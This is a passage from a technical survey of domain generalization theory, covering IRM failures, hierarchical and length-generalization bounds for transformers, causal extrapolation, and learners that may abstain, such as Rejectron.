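EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) guesses the domains using a model trained in the standard way, and it works if that model relies on the unstable feature. The model does so in the first world, the usual colored digits, and EIIL does as well there as IRM without being given the domain labels. In the second world, the standard model relies mostly on color, which is the stable feature, and EIIL does much worse than chance. Tests on the first world alone would have suggested that domain labels are unnecessary.

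Lin and colleagues propose using other information recorded with each example, such as the time or place of collection, to divide the examples into domains between which the unstable relations differ as much as possible. They derive conditions on this information that guarantee success, and prove that the method fails if the conditions do not hold.

### Whether more diverse domains help

Many of these failures involve few training domains, or domains that resemble one another. In the linear model, more varied data fixes them once there are more domains than unstable features. For the IRMv1 penalty, the kind of domain matters more than the number. In the example of Kamath and colleagues, the faulty rule remains no matter how many domains are added in which color disagrees with the label less than 28 percent of the time. The strongest penalty selects the shape rule only if the average rate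 of disagreement is between 29 and 71 percent, which requires some domains where color predicts the label poorly.

In the nonlinear model, the training domains have to approximately cover the range of possible domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM could then be expected to do just as well, so IRM would no longer be needed.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* makes a similar point with a theorem. The theorem assumes that once the stable features are known, the rest of the input doesn't help to predict the label. If the training domains together contain every combination of stable and unstable features, any rule that is optimal in all of them is optimal in every domain. This is covariate shift with overlapping supports, where ERM succeeds given enough data. The colored digits don't fit the theorem, because color helps to predict the label even when the shape is known. ERM fails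 on them even though every combination of shape and color occurs in training. IRM is therefore most useful when the training domains cover the inputs but differ in how the label depends on the input.

The paper adds that nobody can verify coverage from a few training domains. When coverage is incomplete, an extra penalty can still make a good rule more likely, but only if the representation keeps all the information about the stable features. The paper proves that a representation allows a rule that is optimal in every domain if and only if it keeps all this information. Forcing the features to be simpler can discard some of it. In one experiment on PACS, which has four picture styles, a stronger penalty on the information in the features cut accuracy on unseen sketches from 82.6 to 44.1 percent. IRM does not discard information in this way, but it averaged 61.6 percent accuracy over five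 image collections, against 63.3 for ERM.

Even a large number of domains cannot replace an assumption about what domains are like. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies rules that may answer with a set of labels, such as "spam or legitimate" for a doubtful message. A rule succeeds on a domain if, for each label, its answer omits that label for less than a fixed share of the examples that have it. Training and test domains come from one population, and the aim is to determine whether a rule's success rate on the training domains is close to its rate in the population.

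If any domain is possible and the inputs have at least two features, a linear rule's success on the training domains gives no uniform guarantee for other domains, however many training domains there are. Suppose there are three mailboxes, and eight kinds of spam lie around a circle, one for each possible group of the mailboxes (including the empty group). Each mailbox's spam is spread evenly over the four kinds whose group includes it. A straight line can separate any single kind from the rest, and a filter that misses only that kind misses a quarter of the spam in exactly the mailboxes of its group. If the limit is 20 percent, linear filters can therefore fail on any group of mailboxes and succeed on the rest. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that this is possible for any number of domains and any limit.

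This does not contradict the finite domain shattering dimension of Dwork and colleagues, because Tsibulsky and colleagues use no margin between success and failure. Dwork and colleagues require a margin α, and their upper bound on the dimension goes to infinity as α approaches 0.

Learning becomes possible if the inputs with a given label are normally distributed in every domain, with a covariance that is the same across domains up to a scale factor. For each label, a domain is then described by its average input and one number for the scale. Whether a linear rule succeeds depends only on which side of certain flat surfaces these descriptions lie, so the rules can no longer fail on arbitrary groups of domains. With k features and c labels, a linear rule that succeeds on all the training domains fails on at most a share ε of the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of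 training domains is a constant times

c²·(k + ln(c/δ))/ε².

For two labels, ten features, 99 percent confidence and a failure share of 10 percent, the bound is about 6,100 domains times the constant. The guarantee applies only if some linear rule succeeds on every training domain.

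## Guarantees that must hold for every split into seen and unseen inputs

The guarantees so far concern learners that draw random examples, so some of their uncertainty comes from sampling. In their 2026 paper on hierarchical domain generalization, Yang and colleagues remove this source of uncertainty by giving the learner the correct label of every input in a finite region. The learner also knows a class H that contains the true rule, and it has to find the labels of all other inputs. The only remaining question is whether the labels in the seen region determine the rest.

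### Hierarchies and exact recovery

A *hierarchy* is a sequence of finite regions X₁, X₂, X₃, …, each containing the one before, such that every possible input appears in some region. Suppose a spam filter's only input is the number of earlier messages from the sender, which can be any whole number from 0 up. One hierarchy adds these numbers in increasing order, and another starts with the counts for a thousand well-known senders. A hierarchy can also add inputs by population, length or difficulty.

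At level n, the learner receives the labels of all inputs in Xₙ and outputs a rule. It *recovers* the true rule by level N if every rule it outputs from level N onward is correct on all possible inputs. The table gives the exact condition for meeting each of Yang and colleagues' four goals, which differ in what N may depend on.

| N may depend on | Some learner succeeds exactly when |
|---|---|
| The true rule and the hierarchy | H is countable (we can number its rules 1, 2, 3, …) |
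| The hierarchy only | H is finite |
| The true rule only | There are finitely many inputs |
| Neither | There are finitely many inputs |

The last two rows assume that H has more than two rules.

For a countable class, the learner outputs the first rule on its list that fits all the labels so far. If the true rule is number 7, each of the six rules before it is wrong about some input, and every hierarchy eventually includes those inputs. From then on, the learner outputs rule 7. Conversely, a learner that recovers every rule in a class must recover each one from some finite set of labeled inputs. These sets must differ between rules, and there are only countably many of them, so the class must be countable. The class of all possible labelings is uncountable, so no learner can achieve even this weakest goal for it.

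A learner can find the correct rule without ever having enough evidence to confirm it. Suppose H contains the rule "nothing is spam" and, for every number x, the rule "only senders with exactly x earlier messages send spam". If nothing is spam and "nothing is spam" comes first on the list, the learner is right from the start, but at every level infinitely many other rules still fit the labels.

If one N has to work for every rule in H, no two rules can agree on all of X_N, because the learner would receive the same labels for both. If X_N contains k inputs, they have only 2^k possible labelings, so H can have at most 2^k rules. The class of threshold rules on the number of earlier messages is countably infinite. If the inputs arrive in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, the learner recovers the threshold t at level t, so no single level works for all thresholds.

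### Three rules and an adversary

The last two rows of the table follow from an argument about any three yes-or-no rules. On every input, at least two of the three rules give the same answer. There are infinitely many inputs but only three pairs of rules, so at least one pair, f and g, agrees on infinitely many inputs.

The following two-worlds argument uses no probabilities. Suppose that a learner recovers f by level N_f and g by level N_g in every hierarchy. An adversary who chooses the hierarchy can show only inputs on which f and g agree, one per level, through the later of these two levels. The learner then gets the same labels whether f or g is true, so its output must be wrong in one of the two cases.

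For example, suppose the three rules mark a message as spam if the sender has sent fewer than 5, 10 or 20 earlier messages. All three treat senders with 20 or more earlier messages as legitimate, so data from a million such senders, all legitimate, would not rule out any of them. Labeled messages from two senders, one with 7 earlier messages and one with 15, would identify the true rule.

The theorem requires three rules because two can disagree almost everywhere. If the only candidates are "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam", one labeled message identifies the true rule. Yang and colleagues state that their characterizations extend from two labels to any finite number, but with k labels, the argument for this one requires more than k rules. For example, with the labels "spam", "legitimate" and "advertising", the three rules that each assign a single label to every message disagree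 everywhere, so one labeled message again identifies the true rule.

The resulting no-free-lunch theorem holds for any class of at least three rules on infinitely many inputs and for any training size M. Some split of the inputs into M training inputs and the rest makes every learner fail to recover at least one rule in the class, though different learners may miss different rules. The classical theorem needs a class that can label many inputs in every possible way, but three rules are enough here because the adversary also chooses the split.

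Most classes of interest are infinite, and we can sort their rules by a measure of complexity such as program length. If only finitely many rules have complexity at most s, then every hierarchy has some level N(s) that separates them all. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any infinite countable class, the class and its complexity measure alone cannot determine an upper bound on N(s). For every growth rate B(s), there is a hierarchy for which N(s) exceeds B(s) for all sufficiently large s.

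The adversary builds this hierarchy in stages, always keeping a pair of rules that agree on every input shown so far. Because those inputs have only finitely many labelings and infinitely many more complex rules remain, infinitely many of these rules label the shown inputs identically. Among any three of them, two agree on infinitely many of the inputs where the current pair also agrees, and these two become the next pair. If the more complex of the two has complexity s, the adversary shows inputs on which the rules within each pair agree until at least B(s) inputs have appeared, then switches to the new pair.

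An ordering of the inputs can also make learning easy. For any countable class of rules, Yang and colleagues construct a hierarchy of inputs in which level m adds at most m new inputs, and the inputs up to that level distinguish the first m rules from one another.

### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

*Length generalization* fixes one hierarchy, in which level N contains all strings of up to N symbols. Long strings are rare in training data and take more compute to train on, so it matters how well a model trained on short strings handles them. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) showed that if the true rule has complexity at most c, the training length needed is the smallest N for which any two different rules of complexity at most c disagree on some string of up to N symbols. With a shorter training length, at least two of these rules would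 agree on every training string. At length N, a learner that outputs the simplest rule consistent with the labels always succeeds.

This length has a simple formula for finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time, move among a fixed number of states, and answer yes or no according to the state they end in. Chen and colleagues show that strings of length up to 2q − 2 are enough to identify any automaton with q states. For example, checking whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s takes two states, so the bound is 2. The answers on the seven strings of that length or less (counting the empty string) determine where each symbol leads from each state. For ten states, the bound is 18, which means 524,287 strings.

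A standard argument explains the formula. Take two automata with q states each, and put two of their 2q states in the same group if every string of length k or less leads from both to the same answer. For k = 0, there are at most two groups, the states that answer yes and those that answer no. Each time k rises by 1, at least one group splits, unless the splitting is over. If raising k by 1 splits no group, raising it further won't either. There can be at most 2q groups, so the splitting stops by k = 2q − 2.

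The learner must know a limit on q to use this bound. For any N, a larger automaton can count symbols and answer differently on strings longer than N, so strings of length N or less cannot rule it out.

Other classes, such as linear grammars, have no such formula. A *linear grammar* generates strings by repeatedly rewriting a symbol, with at most one rewritable symbol in the string at any time. The palindromes have a linear grammar. For each grammar size c, a sufficient training length exists, but Chen and colleagues prove that no program can compute an upper limit on it from c. If a program could, we could test whether two linear grammars generate the same strings by computing the limit and comparing the grammars on all strings up to that length. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of linear grammars.

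More generally, a computable limit on the length exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. Yang and colleagues show that when no such algorithm exists, there is also no computable limit for any hierarchy whose levels a program can list. Grammars therefore lack a computable limit because of how they describe rules, and sorting the strings differently would not supply one.

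### Bounds for transformers

Much of the theory about transformers, the networks behind today's language models, uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often symbols or conditions have occurred so far in a string and compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealized training procedure, transformers generalize to strings longer than those in training on every task with a C-RASP program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested whether having a C-RASP program predicts this ability on languages that finite automata can recognize. Transformers handled much longer strings when the language had a C-RASP program, but their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length when it did not.

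The guarantee does not include a training length, and in general there is no way to compute one, even for transformers with two layers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If we could compute a sufficient training length, we could decide whether the equation has a solution by running the program on every string up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations.

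A bound does exist if the transformer rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision, including those inside attention. The required length is at most exponential in the size of the network, and some tasks need that much. For example, a one-layer network with about 20 bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2^20 copies of the letter a. On every string shorter than 2^20 symbols, this rule gives the same answers as a rule that rejects every string.

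These limits apply to the hardest rule of a given size, and a training method that favors the right rule can succeed with much shorter strings. In experiments that Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols worked on strings of 150, and others trained on strings of up to 40 worked on strings of 500. Performance always degraded at some greater length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues offer their bounds as one reason, though the usual training methods may also fail to find the right rule even when the data determine it.

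Even where theory guarantees success, the number of training strings needed may be impractical. One example in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is checking that a string has an even number of a's and no more than k of them. A C-RASP program for this task exists for every k, yet trained transformers failed to length-generalize at k = 50. For fixed-precision programs, the paper lowers the worst-case bound on the number of training strings from doubly exponential to exponential in program size. The bound is exponential in k for this task but only polynomial in k for checking that a string has more than k a's, because that program is much shorter. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalized much better on the second task. The difference in the bounds fits this result, but an upper bound cannot prove that the first task needs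 so many strings.

### Ordering the same inputs by difficulty

A generalization bound that holds when inputs are split by length may fail when the same inputs are split another way. For example, the seven binary strings of length at most two are enough to identify a two-state automaton. But a million training strings that contain only 0s are not enough to distinguish the automaton that checks for an even number of 1s from one that always accepts, because both accept every such string.

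Addition is a more realistic case. A rule that adds each column of digits and drops the carry gives the right answer for every sum that needs no carrying, such as 12,345 + 54,321, however long the numbers are. Training on all one-digit sums excludes this rule because some of them carry, such as 5 + 5, but training on a large set of easy sums that never carry does not.

Yang and colleagues therefore warn that a length bound for a transformer does not automatically apply to problems sorted by theorem difficulty, reasoning length or planning horizon. They prove that for any given bound, some reordering breaks it. They do not prove that sorting by difficulty or planning horizon is such a reordering, so a bound may hold for those too, but would need its own proof.

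### Asking for less than exact recovery

A filter can be useful without classifying every possible message correctly, so exact recovery may seem too strict a goal. Yang and colleagues consider several weaker ones.

One such guarantee limits the number of mistakes. The learner predicts the labels of each new level before seeing them, and a level counts as one mistake if any of its predictions is wrong. A single limit for all rules and all hierarchies exists exactly when the class H has finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest d for which someone can ask d yes-or-no questions about labels, choosing each question based on the previous answers, such that every sequence of answers fits some rule in H. A class of 1,024 thresholds has dimension 10, because a binary search among them takes ten questions, so a suitable learner makes at most ten mistakes. The class of all thresholds on the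 whole numbers has no such limit, although its VC dimension is 1.

With thresholds of 5, 10 and 20, a learner that predicts by majority vote among the remaining rules makes at most one mistake in any hierarchy. But that mistake can come after a million well-known senders, so the user cannot tell from this limit when the filter has become reliable. The limit also holds only if someone supplies the correct labels after every level, which does not happen when the filter gets no feedback from its new user.

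Another weaker goal is low error on a fixed target distribution T. This is easy along any one hierarchy, because a learner that fits the labels it has seen can be wrong only on unseen inputs, and the share of T that remains unseen shrinks to 0 as the regions grow. This works for every class, even the class of all labelings, because the learner only has to remember what it has seen.

However, no training size works for all hierarchies if H has more than two rules and T gives every input some probability. If 30 percent of the new mail comes from senders with 5 to 19 earlier messages, the thresholds 5 and 20 disagree on that 30 percent. By the two-worlds argument, every learner that has seen only well-known senders, even a million of them, has an error of at least 15 percent under one of the two thresholds.

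Accepting some error does give a useful guarantee for generalizing to longer strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) compares two fixed-precision transformers, one that defines the task and one that learns it. If they agree on all strings up to a computable length C, they agree on all strings. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to a somewhat greater length K, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any length beyond K. With two symbols, C = 100 and ε = 1 percent, K is 271. The proof represents the comparison as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. On a long random string, such an automaton almost always reaches a state it cannot leave. The basic theorem assumes uniformly random strings, which are unlike text or code, but the paper extends it to some other distributions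 with enough long strings.

They also calculate how many more training strings can make up for using shorter ones. With two symbols and C = 15, their bound requires 32,768 times as many strings if training uses strings of up to 15 symbols, but less than twice as many if it uses strings of up to 30.

Yang and colleagues also consider random examples drawn from a source S. If S can produce every input and H is finite, a large enough sample identifies the true rule with high probability, whatever the target. If H has three rules and any two disagree on at least 1 percent of the source, 637 examples are enough for 99 percent confidence. The required number grows as the smallest disagreement shrinks, much as it grew under covariate shift when the weight ratio was small.

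The two-worlds argument can apply if S cannot produce some inputs, even when it can produce infinitely many others. For any class of at least three rules, and any target that can produce every input, there is a source on which two of the rules always agree, so no number of samples from that source can guarantee an arbitrarily small error on the target.

A uniform guarantee becomes possible for some infinite classes if the learner sees only inputs labeled yes. Yang and colleagues prove that, when each rule labels infinitely many inputs yes, a single training size works for all rules and all orderings exactly when there is a limit on how many yes-inputs two different rules can share. For example, suppose the inputs are pairs of whole numbers and each rule labels yes the points on one line y = ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers. Two different lines share at most one point, so any two points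 identify the line, even if an adversary chooses them.

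## Causal structure and functional form as grounds for extrapolation

The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2, and they differ by less than 0.27 between those points. At x = 10, however, their values are 100 and 262,144. With enough data from between 1 and 2, a learner can distinguish these two functions, but it cannot distinguish two functions that are equal throughout the interval and differ beyond it. To predict at target inputs outside the support of the source, the learner therefore needs an assumption that allows only one continuation of the function.

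Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, proved that continuity is not enough for extrapolation. They study numerical labels and squared error, and judge a predictor by its worst error over a set of possible target domains. Suppose the learner knows the true function on the source's support, but elsewhere knows only that it is continuous. If the target domains reach into a region outside the support, then for every predictor and every number c there is a world, consistent with the training data, in which the predictor's worst error exceeds the best achievable one by at least c. To construct this world, we keep the true function as it is on the support and bend it away from the predictor in that region, as far as c requires. The gap can be arbitrarily large because squared error, unlike an error rate, has no upper limit.

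A limit on the slope bounds the extrapolation error, but the bound grows with distance from the support. Suppose the predictor equals the true function on the support, neither function is steeper than K, and every target input is within distance s of the support. Each function can change by at most Ks over that distance, so the two differ by at most 2Ks at any target input. If no hidden factor affects both the inputs and the label in the target domains, the excess squared error is therefore at most 4K²s². With K = 3, this bound is 0.36 for s = 0.1 and 3,600 for s = 10.

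To predict exactly at any distance, Christiansen and colleagues assume that any two functions in the class that are equal on the support are equal everywhere.

### Lines, polynomials and sums

Straight lines satisfy this assumption because two points determine a line, and polynomials of degree 9 or less satisfy it because ten points determine such a polynomial. Neural networks and smooth functions in general do not, because two of them can agree on the support and differ beyond it.

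The assumption concerns exact knowledge of the function on the support, and noisy data can make it almost useless. Two lines that differ by at most 0.00001 between −1 and 1 differ by at most 0.00002 at x = 2, but two polynomials of degree 9 that are equally close on that interval can differ by 0.7 at x = 2. Exact data would determine both kinds of function, but only the line is safe to extrapolate from realistic measurements.

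Christiansen and colleagues also consider smooth functions that may curve in any way on the support but continue as straight lines outside it, and their estimation method, NILE, uses this class. *Engression* (2023) calls the linearity requirement a stringent constraint and proposes a different assumption, which Aguilar and colleagues summarize as an increasing function applied to the input plus noise. Suppose the label is g(x + noise), where the noise is at most 1 and the largest training input is 2. The labels at x = 2 then range up to g(3), so their spread gives information about g at inputs above 2. A method that fits only the average label at each input loses this information.

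Additive functions can be extended to new combinations of familiar values. Suppose a mail provider predicts how long users take to read a message. In the old mail, short plain messages take 1 minute, short messages with an attachment take 4, and long plain messages take 3. No long message has an attachment. If the reading time is a sum of one term for length and one for the attachment, the attachment adds 3 minutes and the extra length adds 2, so a long message with an attachment takes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 minutes. Without additivity, the old mail is consistent with any reading time for such a message.

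Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove that even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the support of the source distribution without further assumptions. They also prove a guarantee for sums of arbitrary functions, each of one feature or one group of features, under two conditions. The distribution of each feature or group must not change much between source and target, although their joint distribution may change a great deal. The covariance of the features must also be well-conditioned, which means roughly that no feature is close to a linear combination of the others.

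The reading times meet the first condition if two thirds of the new messages are short and plain and one third are long with an attachment, because a third of the messages are then still long and a third still have attachments. If the old mail had contained only short plain messages, taking 1 minute, and long ones with attachments, taking 6, the extra 5 minutes could come from the length, the attachment or both. The learner could then not predict the time for a long plain message, which is why the second condition matters. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* analyzes ERM for sums of a simple and a complex function, and finds that in the most favorable case the error bound depends only on how much the inputs of the complex function shift.

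### Choosing features as an assumption

Engineers often assume a functional form implicitly when they choose how to represent the inputs. The function x² is a straight line when log y is plotted against log x, and 4^(x−1) is a straight line when log y is plotted against x. Aguilar and colleagues fitted lines in both coordinate systems to noisy data from each function between 1 and 2, and tested them from 2 to 10. The errors below are average absolute errors as a percentage of the average size of the true values.

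| True function | Fitted line | Error from 1 to 2 | Error from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log y against log x | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | log y against x | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| 4^(x−1) | log y against log x | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | log y against x | 1.1% | 12.8% |

The bound of Aguilar and colleagues, introduced with the no-free-lunch theorems, applies to cross-validation and held-out error on the training range. In this experiment the typical gap between the functions is about 0.19 and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.2, so the bound reaches 99 percent at about 25 measurements. Validation on the training range could therefore have picked the right coordinates here, but only if they were among those tried.

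A few measurements just past the training range can be very informative. By a corollary in the same paper, measurements taken between 2 and about 2.2 distinguish x² from 4^(x−1) at least as well as the same number taken between 1 and 2.

In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on the sine function between −π and π, one with x as input and the other with sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3 percent on the training range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error rose to 156 percent, while the second's stayed at 0.3 percent. The features sin x and cos x place every input on a circle that the training data already cover, so the second network did not have to extrapolate. This works only because the true function repeats. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, received data from the sine's degree-9 Taylor polynomial rather than from the sine itself.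 Its forecast came within 10 percent of the sine and missed the polynomial by almost 100 percent, so its built-in bias determined the forecast.

Moving the curvature into the features is an older idea. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports an experiment in which networks predicted the motion of bodies under gravity. Networks that received masses and positions did badly on unseen masses and distances. They did better when the researchers supplied each body's mass divided by the squared distance, along with the direction, because the networks then had only a linear function to learn.

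### Rules that use few features

The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues needs no formula for the true rule, only that it depends on few of the n available features. Call a rule *k-sparse* if it uses at most k of them. Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse, and V is the VC dimension of the allowed rules on any fixed set of k features. Given a number of source examples of the order of

((V + k·ln n)/ε)·ln(1/(δε)),

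then with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits them all has error at most ε on every target that satisfies one condition. The features used by f or h, taken together, must have the same joint distribution in the source and the target. All the other features may change in any way.

The proof relies on the fact that whether f and h disagree about an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, so they disagree equally often in both domains. The ordinary guarantee keeps this disagreement below ε on the source, and therefore on the target. The term k·ln n appears because we don't know which features matter, and there are at most n^k ways to choose them. For k = 10 it is 69 with a thousand features and 138 with a million, so it grows slowly as irrelevant features are added.

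In the cats and dogs example, the theorem covers any sparse rule that ignores the top-left pixel, provided the pixels that it and the true rule use are distributed as before. It doesn't cover the rule that swaps the answers when the top-left pixel is yellow. If the true rule needs exactly k features, the swapped rule needs k + 1, so a learner limited to k features cannot choose it. With a looser limit, the learner can choose the swapped rule, which still fits the data.

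Sparsity also doesn't distinguish between two equally sparse rules. In the spam example with links and unknown senders, each competing rule uses one feature. Each feature is equally common in the old and new mail, but the two features occur together only in the old mail, which is why the theorem requires their joint distribution to match. The learner can use unlabeled target inputs to check this for the features in its own rule, but it can't check the features in the true rule without knowing which they are.

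Aaronson and colleagues relax the condition so that the relevant features need only overlap. If their weight ratio is at least r, the number of examples grows by a factor of about 1/r. When no sparse rule is perfect, the bound on the target error becomes (e + λ)/r + ε, where e is the lowest source error of any sparse rule and λ is the joint error from the domain adaptation bounds.

The theorem takes the list of features as given, and which rules count as sparse depends on that list. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946 with the word "grue", which in Aaronson and colleagues' version means green until January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. With object type and time as the features, "emeralds are green" uses one feature and "emeralds are grue" uses two, so sparsity favors green. For someone whose basic concepts were grue and "bleen"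 (blue until that date and green afterwards), "emeralds are grue" would use one feature and "emeralds are green" two. Aaronson and colleagues reduce this dependence by also proving the result for rules that use a few linear combinations of features, because rotating the axes doesn't change how many combinations a rule needs. But redefining green as grue is not a rotation, so this version still relies on having suitable features.

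In the paper's experiment on census data, a linear classifier trained in California and tested in Texas predicted whether people earn more than $50,000. The researchers varied how many of 711 columns it could use. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8 percent with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3 percent with about 700, while accuracy on held-out Californians stayed near 87.6 percent. Aaronson and colleagues measured how far individual columns had shifted, not whether the relevant ones overlapped jointly, so they present the result as an association and not as a test of the theorem. They also leave open how to find the relevant features or combinations efficiently. The theorem also doesn't establish that ordinary training prefers sparse rules, as it would have to for a real network to succeed on the cat photos.

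### Predicting from causes

Knowledge of causes can indicate which features are likely to change between domains. A *structural causal model* describes how each variable is produced from its direct causes and some noise. An *intervention* replaces the mechanism that produces one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If we treat each new domain as the result of an intervention, a predictor that uses only the direct causes of the label keeps working as long as the intervention does not change the label's mechanism.

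Suppose a hospital predicts the severity of an illness, Y, from a patient's exposure, E, and a test reading, R. Y is E plus noise and R is Y plus noise, where the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. At another hospital, the test might read 10 units too high, or a new treatment might lower every patient's severity by 10. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors.

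| Prediction | Source | Machine reads 10 too high | Treatment lowers severity by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| R | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| (E + R)/2 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

In the source, the best predictor is the average of exposure and the reading. When only the machine changes, predicting from exposure is safe, because exposure causes the illness. When the treatment changes how exposure leads to illness, predicting from the reading is safe, because the machine still measures severity the same way. A predictor that gives the reading a weight b has an extra error proportional to b² in the first case and to (1 − b)² in the second, so no weight is safe in both. Any method that imposes one fixed invariance on its predictor, as IRM does, therefore suits only some changes.

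Christiansen and colleagues show that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor if, in at least one possible domain, the inputs are independent of every hidden influence on the label, as when a broken machine prints random readings. In that domain the inputs carry no information about the label's noise, so no predictor can have an error below the variance of that noise. The causal predictor has exactly this error in every domain, so no predictor can have a lower worst-case error.

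This caution increases the error when the possible changes are small. If no machine is off by more than 1 unit, the average of exposure and reading has an error of at most 0.75, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. But if that limit is wrong, the average can do much worse, as the table shows.

A learner that knows the causes still needs an assumption about functional form. If the new hospital has patients with higher exposures than anyone in the source, the learner has to extend the curve, and the impossibility theorem for continuous functions applies even if the learner knows the causal function perfectly on the support.

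### What an agent must know to adapt

Causal knowledge helps a learner adapt. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a learner cannot do equally well without it when the set of shifts is large enough. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls below the best possible one.

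The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing it, and random mixtures of such interventions. If an agent makes optimal decisions under all of these shifts, then for almost all environments its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff.

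For example, suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients without examining them, and scores 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone. Without any intervention, 80 percent are sick, so she treats. If a cure has already worked on a randomly chosen share q of the patients, and she knows q, the share still sick is 0.8·(1 − q). An optimal doctor stops treating when this falls below 1/2, which happens once q exceeds 37.5 percent. Anyone who sees her switch at that point can work out that 80 percent were sick originally.

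The same method reveals causes. Suppose she switches at 44 percent when everyone has been exposed to a virus and at 17 percent when no one has. We can infer from her decisions that 90 percent of exposed people and 60 percent of unexposed people fall ill. If exposure had no effect on the illness, forcing it on people would not change her switching point.

If an agent's decisions are only close to optimal, the causal model can be recovered from them only approximately. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, she may switch anywhere between 31 and 44 percent, and the implied share of sick patients is between 73 and 89 percent. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, although weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions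 with low regret.

The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment, that the variables have finitely many values, and that the decision not influence the environment. The last condition excludes most problems with a sequence of actions, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned environments, such as ones where a variable affects only the spread of the payoff and not its average. The agent is also told which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that performs well without this information would also perform well with it.

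The main objection is that the theorem requires extreme robustness. The agent must do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it never observes, and a system that handles a dozen new hospitals falls far short of this. Richens and Everitt acknowledge the limitation and expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply only part of the causal model. They conclude that the agent "must have learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions across all shifts contain the same information as the model, so an observer could extract it. The theorem does not establish that the agent stores or uses anything resembling a causal graph.

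Despite these limits, the theorem matters for domain generalization, because data from one source often fail to determine the causal direction. Suppose 30 percent of the source population has a disease, and 80 percent of the people with a vitamin deficiency have it. The deficiency may cause the disease, or the disease may cause the deficiency, and the records would be the same either way. In the target, a change of diet has made everyone deficient, and the learner knows this. If the deficiency causes the disease, 80 percent of the target population has the disease. If the disease causes the deficiency, the figure is still 30 percent. Predicting the disease for everyone is wrong 70 percent of the time in the second case, and predicting it for no one is wrong 80 percent of the time in the first. More records from the source cannot help, but an experiment that changed some people's vitamin levels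 in the source could.

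## Guarantees for learners that may abstain

Nearly all the results so far concern learners that must label every target input. If the learner may abstain, some guarantees hold however much the inputs change. For example, when a new user receives messages only from half-known senders, a learner that must label every message has an error of at least 1/2 in one of two possible worlds. A filter that leaves those messages for the user to judge makes no mistakes in either world.

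### Few mistakes on the target, few refusals on the source

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a model called *PQ learning*, where P and Q are their names for the source and the target. The learner gets labeled source inputs and unlabeled target inputs. It outputs a rule h and a set of inputs on which it will answer, and it refuses all the others. One rule f, from a known class H of finite VC dimension V, gives the correct labels in both domains. For every source, every target and every f in H, the learner must ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that

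(chance of refusing a source input) + (chance of answering a target input wrongly) ≤ ε.

A learner that refuses every input makes no mistakes, but it fails this test because it refuses source inputs. The definition doesn't limit refusals in the target, because a learner with a guarantee has to refuse the half-known senders.

Some classes require the unlabeled target inputs. Suppose spam consists of the messages whose familiarity scores lie in one unknown interval, and all the old mail in the sample is legitimate. The spam interval could then lie in any gap between neighboring scores. Little old mail falls into any one gap, but all of the new mail could. Without target inputs, the learner would have to refuse every gap, and the gaps cover nearly every possible score. If it sees the target inputs, it can refuse only the gaps that contain more than, say, ten new messages and call the rest legitimate.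 The spam interval fits into only one gap, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes on the new sample.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension. It takes n inputs from each domain and works as follows:

1. Run ERM on the labeled source sample to get a rule h, and start by accepting every input.
2. Among the rules in H that agree with h on the whole source sample, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most target inputs still accepted.
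3. If c and h disagree on at most a share ε of the target sample, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

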